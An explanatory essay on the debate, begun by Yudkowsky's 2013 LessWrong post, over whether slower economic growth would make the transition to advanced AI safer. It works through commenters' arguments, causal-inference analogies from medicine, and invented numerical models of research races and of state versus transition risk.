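# Would slower economic growth make the transition to advanced AI safer?

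## The question and the terms it uses

A growing economy has more to spend on nearly everything, including research on artificial intelligence. Since the early 2010s, a small group of writers on the long-term risks of AI have disagreed about how economic growth affects those risks. Some think slower growth would give humanity a better chance of building AI that outperforms people without losing control of it or dying out. Others think it would lower that chance or leave it about the same.

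Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether a world with 4% annual economic growth or one with 1% is more likely to get friendly AI before unfriendly AI. He used "friendly AI" ("FAI" in the title) for advanced AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare, and "unfriendly AI" for advanced AI whose goals are not. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he posted the question on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 12 June 2013. He could not recall anyone in his circle debating it before. He phrased it in terms of "Everett branches", which are parallel histories in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and a few readers objected to mixing physics with ordinary uncertainty. The question does not depend on the physics and can be asked about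 two imagined worlds with different growth rates.

He expected slower growth to be better. He pictured a race between safety work and work that would lead to unfriendly AI. He thought safety work needed a long chain of insights, each building on the last, while the other work could use many people and a lot of computing power at once, so faster growth would mostly bring the deadline closer. He wrote that he would prefer worlds in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to worlds in which it was due in 2035, which at the time meant 42 years to prepare instead of 22.

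The conclusion bothered him. He had grown up on books that celebrated markets and technology, and he assumed that growth accounts for a huge part of human welfare, perhaps most of the difference between the Middle Ages and the present. He still thought "growth is good" was an excellent first approximation for any future of steady technological progress. But if everything depended on the race, then the long run of weak growth in rich countries, which some economists call the Great Stagnation, might be lucky. He had ideas for raising a country's growth rate, such as a city-wide fleet of self-driving electric cars, and had thought of collecting them in a post. Now he was somewhat reluctant to publish anything that would leave everyone worse off if it worked, even if it was unlikely to work.

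Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid or seize chances that come along to help growth. He added a note to the post clarifying that he was not proposing that anyone slow the world economy, since deliberate attempts would probably have very small effects and many would be risky. An anonymous commenter gave voting as an example of where the choice arises, since a voter may have to pick between candidates who differ mainly in what they would do for the economy. Another commenter suspected a bias towards the status quo and asked whether the same person should look for ways to reduce growth if it happened to be two points higher. If slower growth is better, the answer would seem to be yes, at least until some other consideration outweighs the benefit.

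He also warned against counting the ways growth helps safety work without counting the ways it helps everyone else working on AI. Faster growth leaves more money for people who want to fund safety work, should produce more gifted researchers, and might bring forward technologies for raising human intelligence. These benefits alone don't settle the question, because the same growth also gives more money and more gifted researchers to the rest of the field.

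### Growth rates and doubling times

Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in an economy's total output, adjusted for inflation. Output usually means gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The *Economic growth* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with money and effort, lists population, investment and innovation as the usual sources of growth. An economy that doubles only because it has twice as many workers is no richer per person. Growth in how much each worker produces does make people richer on average, and it changes what a single researcher can get done in a career.

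Small differences in growth rates compound. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 18 years at 4% and about 70 years at 1%. Vaniver, one of Yudkowsky's commenters, calculated both doubling times and remarked that the two worlds would need very different abilities to cope with change. After fifty years, the faster economy is about seven times its starting size and the slower one about 1.6 times.

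*Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* takes 2.65% as the average growth rate for 2015 to 2022, based on World Bank data. Growth of 4% would be well above that average, and 1% would be well below it. Countries have sustained both rates for long periods, and neither is a boom or a collapse.

### What counts as success

"Friendly AI first" is a narrow description of a good outcome. A broader one is a *safe transition*, in which AI that exceeds humans at most work arrives without human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One of the 2013 commenters pointed out that if a war has already left the planet uninhabitable, it makes no difference which AI project would have finished first. Such a war would also rule out a safe transition, so any effect growth has on the odds of one counts under the broader description.

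Two kinds of research directly affect the outcome. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more. *Safety research* makes them do what people intend and keeps them under control. These categories fit the 2013 vocabulary fairly well, but not perfectly, because nobody sets out to build unfriendly AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky equated unfriendly AI with artificial general intelligence, the field's ordinary aim, because he expected a system built without solving the safety problem to be unfriendly by default. He therefore had in mind a race between safety research and the rest of AI research.

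One reader wondered why friendly and unfriendly AI should need different research if they could share the same methods and differ only in their goals. Another replied that the builders of a friendly system must understand how the whole thing works to be confident that it will keep the goals they gave it. A system that nobody fully understands may still perform very well, given enough processing power, but its makers could not predict what it would do without switching it on. This reply assumes a good deal about how advanced AI would be built, but it does explain why a world might reach capable AI well before it reaches AI that it can trust.

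### Pace and level

The word "growth" covers two things that are easily confused. *Pace* is how fast output rises, and *level* is how rich a society is when a given event happens. A country with a high growth rate may still be poor.

Much of the early argument about Yudkowsky's question was about how wealthy the world was rather than how fast it grew. Paul Christiano, who argued the other side at greatest length, expected better education and public debate to help people handle AI well, and war and other pressures to make them handle it badly. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, that he was not asking whether the present world would be stronger or wiser if it were poorer. He was asking about a world that had grown faster since 1913 and reached the actual 2013 level of economic development in 2003. Would that world be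 in a slightly better or slightly worse position with respect to friendly AI?

People in the faster-growing world have the same incomes, much the same computers and equally good universities. But they have had ten fewer years to get used to inventions as they came, and ten fewer years for any developments, good or bad, that depend on the passage of time rather than on growth. Yudkowsky thought this version of the question "a lot more subtle", and the difference in growth rates is indeed small. Growth at 3% a year multiplies output about nineteenfold over a century. Achieving the same rise in ninety years would take average growth of about 3.3%, only a third of a percentage point more. His original question compared growth of 4% and 1%, a much larger gap. The same rise would take about 75 years at 4% and nearly 300 at 1%.

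The question in this form is about the speed of growth, so showing that richer countries are wiser does not answer it. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik reviewed the usual reasons for thinking that growth makes people more careful. Growth brings more trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners and war less likely. It also tends to promote democracy and stability, and it leaves more room for reflection. Tomasik accepted all of these reasons but observed that the benefits seem to depend on how much a society produces, not on how quickly its output is rising. If both worlds reach advanced AI at the same level of wealth, both have the benefits of that wealth. The remaining question is whether a society gains more wisdom for each step in wealth and technology when it takes those steps quickly or slowly.

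Tomasik gave the example of a medieval society that races to the verge of general AI. He granted that its beliefs and institutions would improve rapidly, but doubted that they could match what the real world learned over the intervening centuries. The example is extreme because it compresses centuries of change into a short span, and it leaves open how much would be lost if the same progress took ninety years instead of a hundred. It does show that a society can be rich enough to build a technology when it has been rich for only a short time.

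Separating pace from level depends on an assumption about what brings AI about. Tomasik considered that AI might arrive when the world's annual output reaches a certain level, or when its cumulative output reaches a certain total, as if each year's output funded a share of the necessary research whether or not the economy was growing. A third possibility is that the date of AI hardly depends on the wider economy. The thresholds in the table are invented and only illustrate the pattern.

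| What brings AI about | World growing at 1% | World growing at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output reaches twice today's | After 70 years, with output at 2 times today's | After 18 years, with output at 2 times today's |
| Total output from now on reaches 100 times this year's | After 70 years, with output at 2 times today's | After 41 years, with output at 5 times today's |
| AI arrives in 30 years whatever the economy does | After 30 years, with output at 1.3 times today's | After 30 years, with output at 3.2 times today's |

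Only the first case has both worlds equally rich when AI arrives, so that they differ only in pace. In the second, the faster world has less time but is far richer when AI arrives, and the benefits of that wealth count in its favour. Tomasik made the same point with an extreme case: if a world with no growth also made no moral progress, it would be better to grow, because AI would arrive anyway and people would be no wiser by then. In the third case, growth doesn't bring AI sooner, so if wealth makes societies more careful, that is a reason to prefer the faster world. Yudkowsky's comparison of 2013 with 2003 belongs to the first case, since he held the economic level fixed and changed only the date. Applying it to actual growth means assuming that AI research keeps roughly in step with the rest of the economy.

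### The answers people have given

Some others shared Yudkowsky's view that slower growth helps. Wei Dai, another regular on the forum, had assumed the same without thinking about it much, though the discussion made him less certain. Tomasik also leaned towards this view, but he listed growth among the issues whose overall effect he thought was unclear.

Others have held that faster growth helps. Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), accepted Yudkowsky's premises about research but argued that they support faster growth. Christiano also expected the net effect of growth to be positive. Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion in *Existential risk and economic growth* (2020), using an economic model of how societies trade consumption against safety. One commenter on the paper took the model to imply that a sudden enough burst of growth would nearly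 eliminate the risk of extinction, and doubted that this could be right.

A third answer is that growth makes almost no difference. Christiano estimated in 2013 that the harm Yudkowsky's account implied from a 1% rise in economic productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse, given how unlikely he found the whole account. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) concluded that progress has little effect on how things turn out in the very long run, despite the common argument that it should be very valuable now because it has gone with large gains in the past.

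Finally, some of Yudkowsky's first commenters thought the question incomplete, because nobody can say what slower growth would do without knowing what slowed it.

Yudkowsky said during the debate that it had made him question his view, but not yet reject it. He later published advice to central banks on how to speed up growth. A commenter on *If tech progress might be bad, what should we tell people* could not tell whether he had changed his mind, and suggested, presumably as a joke, that the advice might be bad on purpose.

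## Why economic growth cannot change with all else equal

People who ask whether a change would be better usually mean better if everything else stayed the same. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, roystgnr argued that this question cannot be asked about economic growth, because growth is a total over nearly all human activity and cannot change unless some of that activity changes too. The commenter concluded that the question has no definite meaning until someone specifies what else changes. Even a narrower question about charities and activists who try to raise growth would have no single answer, because different charities and policies would probably affect friendly AI differently.

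In the same thread, the commenter Mitchell_Porter asked whether Earths with dumber politicians have a better chance at friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that he would accept slightly dumber politicians if they slowed growth and made no other bad decisions that mattered for AI. He would like it even better if they cut science funding and left growth intact. But he worried that worse politicians might do harm in ways he had not imagined. Real politicians are unlikely to meet his condition, since whatever makes them worse at managing an economy probably makes them worse at other things. His preferred option doesn't involve slower growth, which suggests that he cared about growth mainly as a stand-in for the pace of research. Another commenter, Kawoomba, similarly said that technological growth is what matters and that economic growth can only serve as a proxy for it.

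### What the growth figure adds up

An economy's output is the sum of what its sectors produce. Each sector contributes its own growth rate multiplied by its share of output:

*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *w*ᵢ is sector *i*'s share of the economy at the start of the year, and *g*ᵢ is its inflation-adjusted growth over the year. The formula follows from the definition of a total, so it holds in every economy. Total growth *g* therefore cannot fall with all else strictly equal, because at least one sector's share or growth rate would have to change.

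A looser reading of "all else equal" would let one sector slow down and hold the others fixed. This is possible in theory, though in practice sectors buy from each other and compete for the same workers. It also requires choosing which sector slows. A slowdown in house building and one in computing could each lower total growth by one percentage point, but their effects on AI research would be very different.

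Total growth is also a poor guide to what is happening in small sectors. Suppose, for illustration, that AI research makes up 1% of output. Total growth would be about 2% if AI research doubled in a year while everything else grew by 1%, and also if AI research stood still while everything else grew by 2%. Kawoomba thought that research and development is such a small part of world output that "any old effect can dominate it", and Yudkowsky agreed. Kawoomba's example was a new cold war, which could slow the economy and speed up research with military uses.

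Total growth can also be broken down by country or by person instead of by sector. One commenter favoured growth in the poorest countries because it would add almost nothing to research. Another pointed out that the same 20% rise in world wealth would do little for most people's lives if it went to the richest 2%, but a great deal if it went to the poorer half.

### Slowdowns with opposite effects

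Sector growth rates depend on factors such as laws, inventions and the number of people in work. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wondered whether he had causation backwards, since technological progress seemed to lead to economic growth more than the reverse. We can make this objection precise by treating growth and safety as results of the same underlying conditions.

Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ stand for those conditions, and let *S* be the probability of a safe transition. Growth and safety both depend on the whole list:

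*g* = *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and *S* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

If condition *i* alone moves by a small amount, growth changes by ∂*G*/∂*x*ᵢ for each unit of the movement, and safety by ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ. The change in *S* for each point of growth is therefore

*r*ᵢ = (∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ) / (∂*G*/∂*x*ᵢ)

provided that the condition affects growth at all. There is one such ratio for every condition that does. "The effect of growth on safety" would be a single number only if all the ratios were equal.

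An example with three conditions makes this concrete. All the numbers are invented. The conditions are investment in computing (*c*), trust between governments (*t*) and the size of the workforce (*w*), each measured as a difference from its present value. The units are such that one unit of any condition is worth one percentage point of growth. Growth today is 3% and the odds of a safe transition are 60%. In percentages,

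*g* = 3 + *c* + *t* + *w*

*S* = 60 − 8*c* + 10*t* − *w*

In this example, more investment in computing makes the transition less safe, more trust makes it safer, and a larger workforce makes it very slightly less safe.

| What changes | Growth | Odds of a safe transition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 60% |
| Investment in computing falls by one unit | 2% | 68% |
| Trust between governments falls by one unit | 2% | 50% |
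| The workforce shrinks by one unit | 2% | 61% |
| Trust falls by one unit and computing rises by one | 3% | 42% |

The first two slowdowns each reduce growth by one point, but one raises the odds by eight points and the other lowers them by ten. The worst outcome in the table is in the last row, where the odds fall by eighteen points even though growth does not change.

The objection could also rule out reasonable claims about other aggregates. Temperature sums up the motion of countless molecules, yet it makes sense to say that warmth melts butter, because butter melts in much the same way whether the warmth comes from a stove or from sunlight. An aggregate has an effect in the ordinary sense when different ways of changing it lead to the same result, or nearly the same. A claim about only the direction of the effect requires even less. If every likely cause of slower growth raised the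 odds of a safe transition, it would be true that slower growth helps, even though no single number could describe the size of the effect.

Yudkowsky's argument is easiest to defend as a claim about one effect that all slowdowns share, which is more time before unfriendly AI arrives. If that effect is large and the other effects of slowdowns are small or tend to cancel out, it is reasonable to talk about the effect of growth and treat the rest as noise. But a slowdown gives more time only if AI research slows along with the economy, and the sector accounting shows that research making up a tiny share of output can speed up while overall growth slows.

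### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers face this problem whenever a quantity can change in more than one way. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. The researchers do not know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it. Different diets lower the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments on low-cholesterol diets give conflicting results.

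In their numerical version, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other low. A person with high HDL and low LDL has a 10% chance of heart disease, compared with 80% for a person with low HDL and high LDL. Their figures imply that about 48% of the population has the disease, so a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could greatly reduce or greatly increase a typical person's risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the total does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which are the actual causes.

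They considered four ways to answer someone who asks what setting the total to medium would do. One could list every possible effect (here 10% and 80%), assign probabilities to the underlying values and work from those, say "can't tell", or report one possible result as if it were the only one. They considered the last answer misleading. A randomised trial of a single cholesterol drug would produce that kind of answer, because its results would not show how much the effect depended on the choice of drug. Studying one recession and reporting the result as the effect of slower growth would be the same mistake.

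Spirtes and Scheines then changed the numbers so that both routes to medium cholesterol give a 30% chance of heart disease. With these numbers, the question has a definite answer however the treatment works. This agreement holds only for particular values, so it would be a coincidence unless there were some reason for it. It also covers only heart disease. The effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone still varies with the route. Similarly, if growth falls by a percentage point and stays there, total output takes longer to double whatever the cause, but the effect on the safety of AI may depend on the cause.

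Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman questioned whether it makes sense to ask how many deaths obesity causes. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* explains their reasoning and disputes it. Researchers may find that people with a body mass index of 20 (a measure of weight relative to height) live longer than heavier people, but they usually can't tell how each of those people came to have that weight. Exercise and liposuction could both lower the index but affect lifespan differently. Hernán and Taubman therefore thought that what would have happened to the heavier people at an index of 20 was too vague to support a causal claim.

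*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard would rule out too much. High blood pressure and high cholesterol could no longer count as causes of disease either, and epidemiologists could study only interventions, although they have had much success studying other kinds of causes. *Educational note* adds that researchers could study obesity as a cause of heart disease in almost the same way as they would study lack of exercise. They could follow a group of people from the age of 20, record both their weight and their exercise, and adjust for other differences between them.

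This defence works better for obesity than for growth. Obesity is a state of the body, and body fat may strain the heart however it got there. Growth is more like total cholesterol, a number calculated from its parts. Governments and investors do react to the published growth figure, and a statistical office could change that figure and nothing else by making a mistake. Their reactions would then be an effect of the number alone, but the debate about AI is not about that effect.

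Researchers can test whether an aggregate causes an outcome by changing it in several ways and comparing the results. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes one such proposal. Yanovski and colleagues noted that a trial can assign people to a diet or an exercise programme but cannot directly assign them to lose weight, and suggested randomly assigning people to several treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount in every group, weight loss itself is a plausible explanation. The equivalent evidence for growth would be slowdowns with different causes but similar effects on the odds of a safe transition. However, researchers cannot assign slowdowns to countries at random, and the transition to advanced AI has no earlier cases to compare. They could at most compare how slowdowns affect earlier steps, such as research spending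 or support for international agreements, and these may be poor guides to the final outcome.

### Averaging over the likely causes

Someone might accept all this and still want to know the average effect of slower growth across its possible causes. A forecaster may learn that growth has slowed before anyone knows why, and an average seems better than no answer. Doctors likewise give advice about weight without knowing how each patient will lose it.

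The cholesterol example has an average of this kind. Among people with medium total cholesterol, about 73% have high LDL and 27% have high HDL. Weighting the two risks by these shares gives a 61% chance of heart disease. That is a good estimate for a patient if the doctor knows nothing else about them. It is a poor estimate for any particular drug, because a drug that always worked through the same type of cholesterol would leave its users with a risk of either 80% (high LDL) or 10% (high HDL).

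For growth, the weights depend on how much each condition varies. Suppose that the conditions vary independently and that their effects add up, as in the invented example. Then the best straight-line forecast of safety from growth has the slope

(*r*₁*v*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)

where *v*ᵢ is the variance in growth that comes from condition *i*. A condition that explains most of the ups and downs in growth dominates the average, even if it hardly affects safety. If the workforce accounts for 60% of the variance, trust for 30% and computing for 10%, each point of growth lost goes with a fall of 1.6 points in the odds of a safe transition. Swapping the shares of trust and computing turns this into a rise of 2 points. Nothing about how the conditions affect AI has changed between the two cases, only how often and how strongly they move.

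These weights are hard to estimate. They should describe slowdowns between now and the arrival of advanced AI, which may have a different mix of causes from past slowdowns. Conditions also tend to change together, so the calculation has to include the links between them. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes a similar problem in medicine. Mothers who start breastfeeding may continue for different lengths of time, add other food or use a bottle, so "starting breastfeeding" covers several treatments. An effect estimated for one group of mothers may not carry over predictably to a new setting.

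Medical researchers sometimes publish an average anyway and state what it assumes. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, a study of Belgium, estimated how much disease a lower body mass index would prevent. It acknowledges that a single estimate implicitly treats all ways of lowering the index as equally effective, and calls this unlikely to hold. An average for growth would need a similar statement, as well as a description of which slowdowns it covered. Researchers could instead specify the whole change in advance, for instance by assuming that every activity slows in the same proportion, but their answer may not hold for any real slowdown.

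### Good news, good interventions and personal choices

Yudkowsky asked whether slower growth is good news and whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to help growth. A third question is whether causing slower growth would make a safe transition more likely. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers.

Learning that growth is slow changes a person's estimate of the odds of a safe transition, partly because slow growth is evidence about the kind of world they live in. Yudkowsky wrote, half-jokingly, that he ought to look for investments that would pay off if the rich countries stagnated indefinitely, since most of the histories in which humanity survived would be like that. Someone who made these investments would be betting on stagnation without doing anything to cause it.

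An intervention changes growth from outside, so the new growth rate is not evidence about conditions that were already in place. Spirtes and Scheines draw this distinction with heart disease. In their example, 20% of people have high HDL, but their figures imply that only about 7% of people with heart disease do, because HDL protects against the disease. Giving someone heart disease would not lower their HDL, so the chance that it is high would still be 20%.

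A second example with invented numbers shows how slow growth could be a sign of a safer world even though causing it would make the world less safe. Suppose the world is either careful or careless about dangerous technology, with equal probability. Careful governments hold back some profitable inventions, so growth is slow in 80% of careful worlds but only 20% of careless ones. Slow growth itself also does some harm in both, perhaps because it leaves less money for safety research.

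| | Odds of a safe transition with fast growth | Odds of a safe transition with slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Careful world | 70% | 65% |
| Careless world | 40% | 35% |

A person who learns that growth is slow should think it 80% likely that the world is careful, which makes the chance of a safe transition 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%. If they learn that growth is fast, the chance is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, which is 13 points lower. But slowing growth without making anyone more careful would lower the chance by five points, whether or not the world is careful. For someone who doesn't yet know whether it is, the chance is 50% if growth is forced to be slow and 55% if it is forced to be fast.

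The growth rate also stops being informative once a person knows enough. Someone who already knows that the world is careful learns nothing more about that from slow growth, so only the harm that slow growth does in this example remains. Someone who knew all the underlying conditions would learn nothing from the growth rate, because those conditions would already determine the odds. The effect of an intervention would also depend on how it worked. Persuading careless governments to be careful would raise the odds in this example even though it would probably slow growth, whereas a badly designed tax might slow growth without making anyone more careful.

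Individuals face even narrower choices, such as whether to start a company, design a policy or give money to a charity, and each of these affects the economy and AI in its own way. One person's effect on world growth may be so small that the other consequences of the choice matter more. One commenter argued that a person who made a lot of money would probably help friendly AI more than the resulting growth would hurt it. Yudkowsky agreed, at least for founders who gave a noticeable part of the wealth to good causes and whose companies were not enormous. Suppose a company adds 50 million dollars a year to a world output of 100 trillion, and its founder gives one million a year to a research field that spends ten million. The company raises world output by 0.00005%, and the gift raises the field's budget by 10%. Even someone who was sure that slower growth would make the transition to advanced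 AI safer could reasonably start the company.

Other commenters discussed reputation. One suggested that ideas for raising growth might make their author better known and so help the cause of friendly AI, but Yudkowsky thought this chain of effects was too fragile to rely on. Another noted that an organisation that wants political respect should not appear to advocate sabotaging the economy. A third thought that practical work against poverty might help the reputation and morale of people concerned about AI more than the added growth would harm their cause. These considerations don't affect whether a slower world would be safer, but any of them could determine what a particular person should do, as could the benefits of growth to the people it would make richer.

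## What changes if everything slows down together

The simplest case is a *uniform slowdown*, in which every human activity slows by the same proportion, including AI research, safety research, schooling, diplomacy and house building. No real slowdown is like this, but the uniform case gives a baseline. If it doesn't change the odds of a safe transition, any effect of a real slowdown must come from the ways in which it is not uniform.

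### A race in which both sides slow down

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai gave a numerical example of the race between safety work and other AI research. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that the world puts 10 units a year into the first and 1 into the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, he estimated that it would arrive after about 35 years.

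These dates come from adding up the work. If yearly work on unfriendly AI starts at 10 units and grows continuously at rate *g*, the total after *T* years is 10 × (exp(*gT*) − 1) / *g*. Setting this equal to 1,000 gives

*T* = ln(1 + 100*g*) / *g*

which is slightly under 36 years at 5%.

| Growth of both kinds of work | Years until unfriendly AI | Safety units done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
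| 2% | 55 | 100 |
| 5% | 36 | 100 |

The last column never changes because safety work gets one unit for every ten that go to the other side, every year. When the other side has its 1,000 units, safety has 100. Economic growth affects how soon the other side gets there, but the outcome depends on the ratio between the two kinds of work. Growth doesn't have to be steady for this to hold. A long recession followed by a boom would give the same result, provided that both kinds of work rose and fell together.

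With Dai's numbers, safety work falls far short in every row, since only a twentieth of what is needed has been done. Dai still thought growth could do harm, because he hoped some event would change the course of the race, and a faster economy leaves fewer years for that to happen. He allowed that growth might make such an event more likely in any given year, but doubted that the increase would be enough to make up for the lost years.

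Suppose the yearly chance of a helpful surprise is 1% in the stagnant world. Over 100 years, that adds up to a 63% chance that one happens in time. Over the growing world's 36 years, the same yearly chance adds up to only 30%. But if the yearly chance rises in proportion to output, the growing world's total is also 63%, because its 36 years contain as much economic activity as the stagnant world's 100. If the yearly chance rises only with the square root of output, the total is 44%. Dai's conclusion therefore holds if the yearly chance rises less than proportionally with output, and the disagreement is over how much less.

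### When safety work keeps its own schedule

Yudkowsky thought that many of the likely reasons for the race to turn out differently centred on the movement around LessWrong and effective altruism, and that this movement was growing faster than the economy. If it spreads mainly by word of mouth, its growth may be close to a *calendar-driven process*, one that does not speed up when the economy does.

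Suppose safety work in Dai's race grows by 10% a year in both worlds. In the stagnant world, it reaches 2,000 units after 53 years, with 47 years to spare. In the world growing at 5%, it has reached only 350 units when unfriendly AI arrives in year 36. To reach 2,000 units exactly on time, safety work has to grow by about 4.5% a year in the stagnant world and by about 16% a year in the growing one.

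Replying to Yudkowsky, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt called this perhaps the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad. But he said that what matters is the elasticity of the movement's growth with respect to economic growth, meaning the percentage by which the movement's growth rate rises when the economy's growth rate rises by 1%. He didn't know how anyone could measure it, but he expected it to be between zero and one, and was more confident that it was above zero than that it was below one.

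We can work out the elasticity at which the two effects cancel.

| Growth of the economy and of other AI research | Growth that safety work needs to finish in time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% |
| 4% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 16.1% |

When economic growth doubles from 2% to 4%, the growth rate that safety work needs rises from 9.6% to 14.0%. Each extra point of economic growth therefore requires a little over two more points from safety work. Because the movement already grows several times faster than the economy, this is a proportional rise of only a little under half. The break-even elasticity over that range is about 0.55. Above that, the safety field gains more from faster growth than it loses from the earlier deadline. Cotton-Barratt's guess for the elasticity is between zero and one, and 0.55 is well inside that range, so the effect could go in either direction.

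The break-even value also depends on what "slower" means. In Dai's race, both worlds start with the same amounts of work and differ only in how fast those amounts rise. The slower world could instead run everything at half speed, so that today's yearly work halves along with every growth rate. The break-even elasticity is then exactly one, and any weaker response makes the slower world better for safety.

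The required growth rates are also hard to believe over such long periods. In the growing world, safety work would have to overtake all other AI research after about 21 years and end up more than five times as large. In the stagnant world, it would have to overtake after about 51 years and end up nine times as large. A young movement can grow quickly because it is small, but its growth usually levels off long before it dominates its field. Under Dai's numbers, slower growth therefore helps, but success isn't likely in either world unless safety needs less work than he supposed or the world puts much more into it for other reasons.

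### Ageing, accidents and wars

Some calendar-driven processes do harm, which counts in favour of faster growth. In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano (2013) considered what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. He thought the main benefit would be that the things people pay for happen faster. But some bad events are by-products of productive activity, and what individuals want is not always good for society. He tried to weigh the benefits against the harms by looking at events, such as industrial accidents, wars and natural disasters, that are not simply by-products of things people value.

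He made the same case to Yudkowsky the following month. He argued that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on what it speeds up more than other things. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, from medical research to improving government, but not ageing or earthquakes. It partly speeds up accidents, conflicts and resource depletion, because economic activity drives only some of their causes. As long as people are mostly trying to do good things, people in a faster-growing world get more of them done for each disaster they suffer.

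His example of education applies the argument to ageing. If everything people do becomes 1% more efficient, they get 1% more education over their lives, because they do not age any faster. Society also loses skills when people die, and a faster-growing society gets further before it has to replace those skills.

We can express the argument about wars in a formula. Let *s* be the speed of all deliberate activity compared with some reference world, and suppose the number of wars per year varies as *s* to the power *k*. The time until advanced AI varies as 1/*s*, so the number of wars before it arrives varies as *s* to the power *k* − 1. Halving the speed then has the following effect:

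| How wars respond to the pace of activity | Wars before advanced AI if everything else runs at half speed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (*k* = 0) | Twice as many |
| Partly (*k* = 0.5) | 41% more |
| In proportion (*k* = 1) | The same number |
| More than in proportion (*k* = 1.5) | 29% fewer |

Christiano claims that *k* is below one for most of the bad things that happen to people. He would have to rule out the possibility in the last row. If rapid change unsettles relations between countries, a fast-growing world could have more wars for each step of progress. His claim also covers the number of wars but not their severity, and a war fought with more advanced weapons may do more damage.

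Yudkowsky asked how any of this would help with AI. He thought ageing and natural disasters were only loosely connected to the very long-term future, and he objected that growth would also speed up computer science. He also doubted that terrorists would ever have the best-funded AI project. Christiano replied that people trying to win a war or prevent a social collapse are more likely to run an AI system they should have delayed, or to choose a less safe line of research. Yudkowsky answered that those decisions would come at much the same stage of scientific development whether growth was fast or slow, and that faster growth would leave less time before then to develop deep theories and spread the movement.

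Yudkowsky and Christiano both started from the neutral baseline but disagreed about which departures from it were large. Yudkowsky named processes that run on calendar time and help, such as the spread of a movement and research that must be done step by step, while Christiano named ones that hurt. Both lists could be right, and the size of each effect is an empirical question. Christiano's general rule that people are mostly trying to do good things also gives less support here than elsewhere, because capabilities research is one of the things people are trying to do, and Yudkowsky sees its success as the danger.

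### The risk of waiting and the risk of arriving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a *state risk* as one that comes with being in a particular condition. It builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody learns to deflect it. A step risk, or *transition risk*, comes from moving to a new condition, and humanity faces it once, however long it has waited. Most of the danger discussed in the debate about advanced AI is transition risk.

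If λ is the yearly state risk before advanced AI, *t* is the number of years until it arrives and *r* is the transition risk, the probability of coming through both is

*S* = exp(−λ*t*) × (1 − *r*)

Waiting lowers the first factor. It can raise the second only if something useful happens in the extra years.

Yudkowsky said he would prefer a delay from 2035 to 2055. In Dai's race, a fall in growth from 3% to about 1.2% would produce this delay. Suppose the transition risk is 20% without the delay and the yearly state risk is 0.1%. Twenty more years of state risk multiply the probability of survival by exp(−0.02), or about 0.98. For the delay to improve the overall chance of survival, the probability of surviving the transition, 1 − *r*, must rise from 0.8 to more than 0.8 / 0.98, so the transition risk must fall below about 18.4%. If the yearly state risk is smaller, a smaller fall in transition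 risk is enough.

| Yearly state risk | A 20-year delay pays if it cuts a 20% transition risk to below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.4% |
| 0.01% | 19.84% |
| 0.0001% | 19.998% |

In a strictly uniform slowdown, people reach the transition having done the same work they would have done anyway, so nothing obvious reduces the transition risk and the delay is a small net loss. For the delay to be a net gain, some process that runs on calendar time has to reduce that risk. The table shows that a small reduction is enough. Even at the highest of the three state risks, the 20-year delay only has to remove about a twelfth of the transition risk.

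The highest figure is much too high for natural disasters. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts humanity's age at about 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a 0.01% chance of wiping out our species each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in ten trillion. Our own survival may be weak evidence, because nobody would be here to calculate the risk if the species had died out. But Ord also puts the typical lifespan of a species at roughly one million years, which suggests a yearly risk of around one in a million, the last row of the table.

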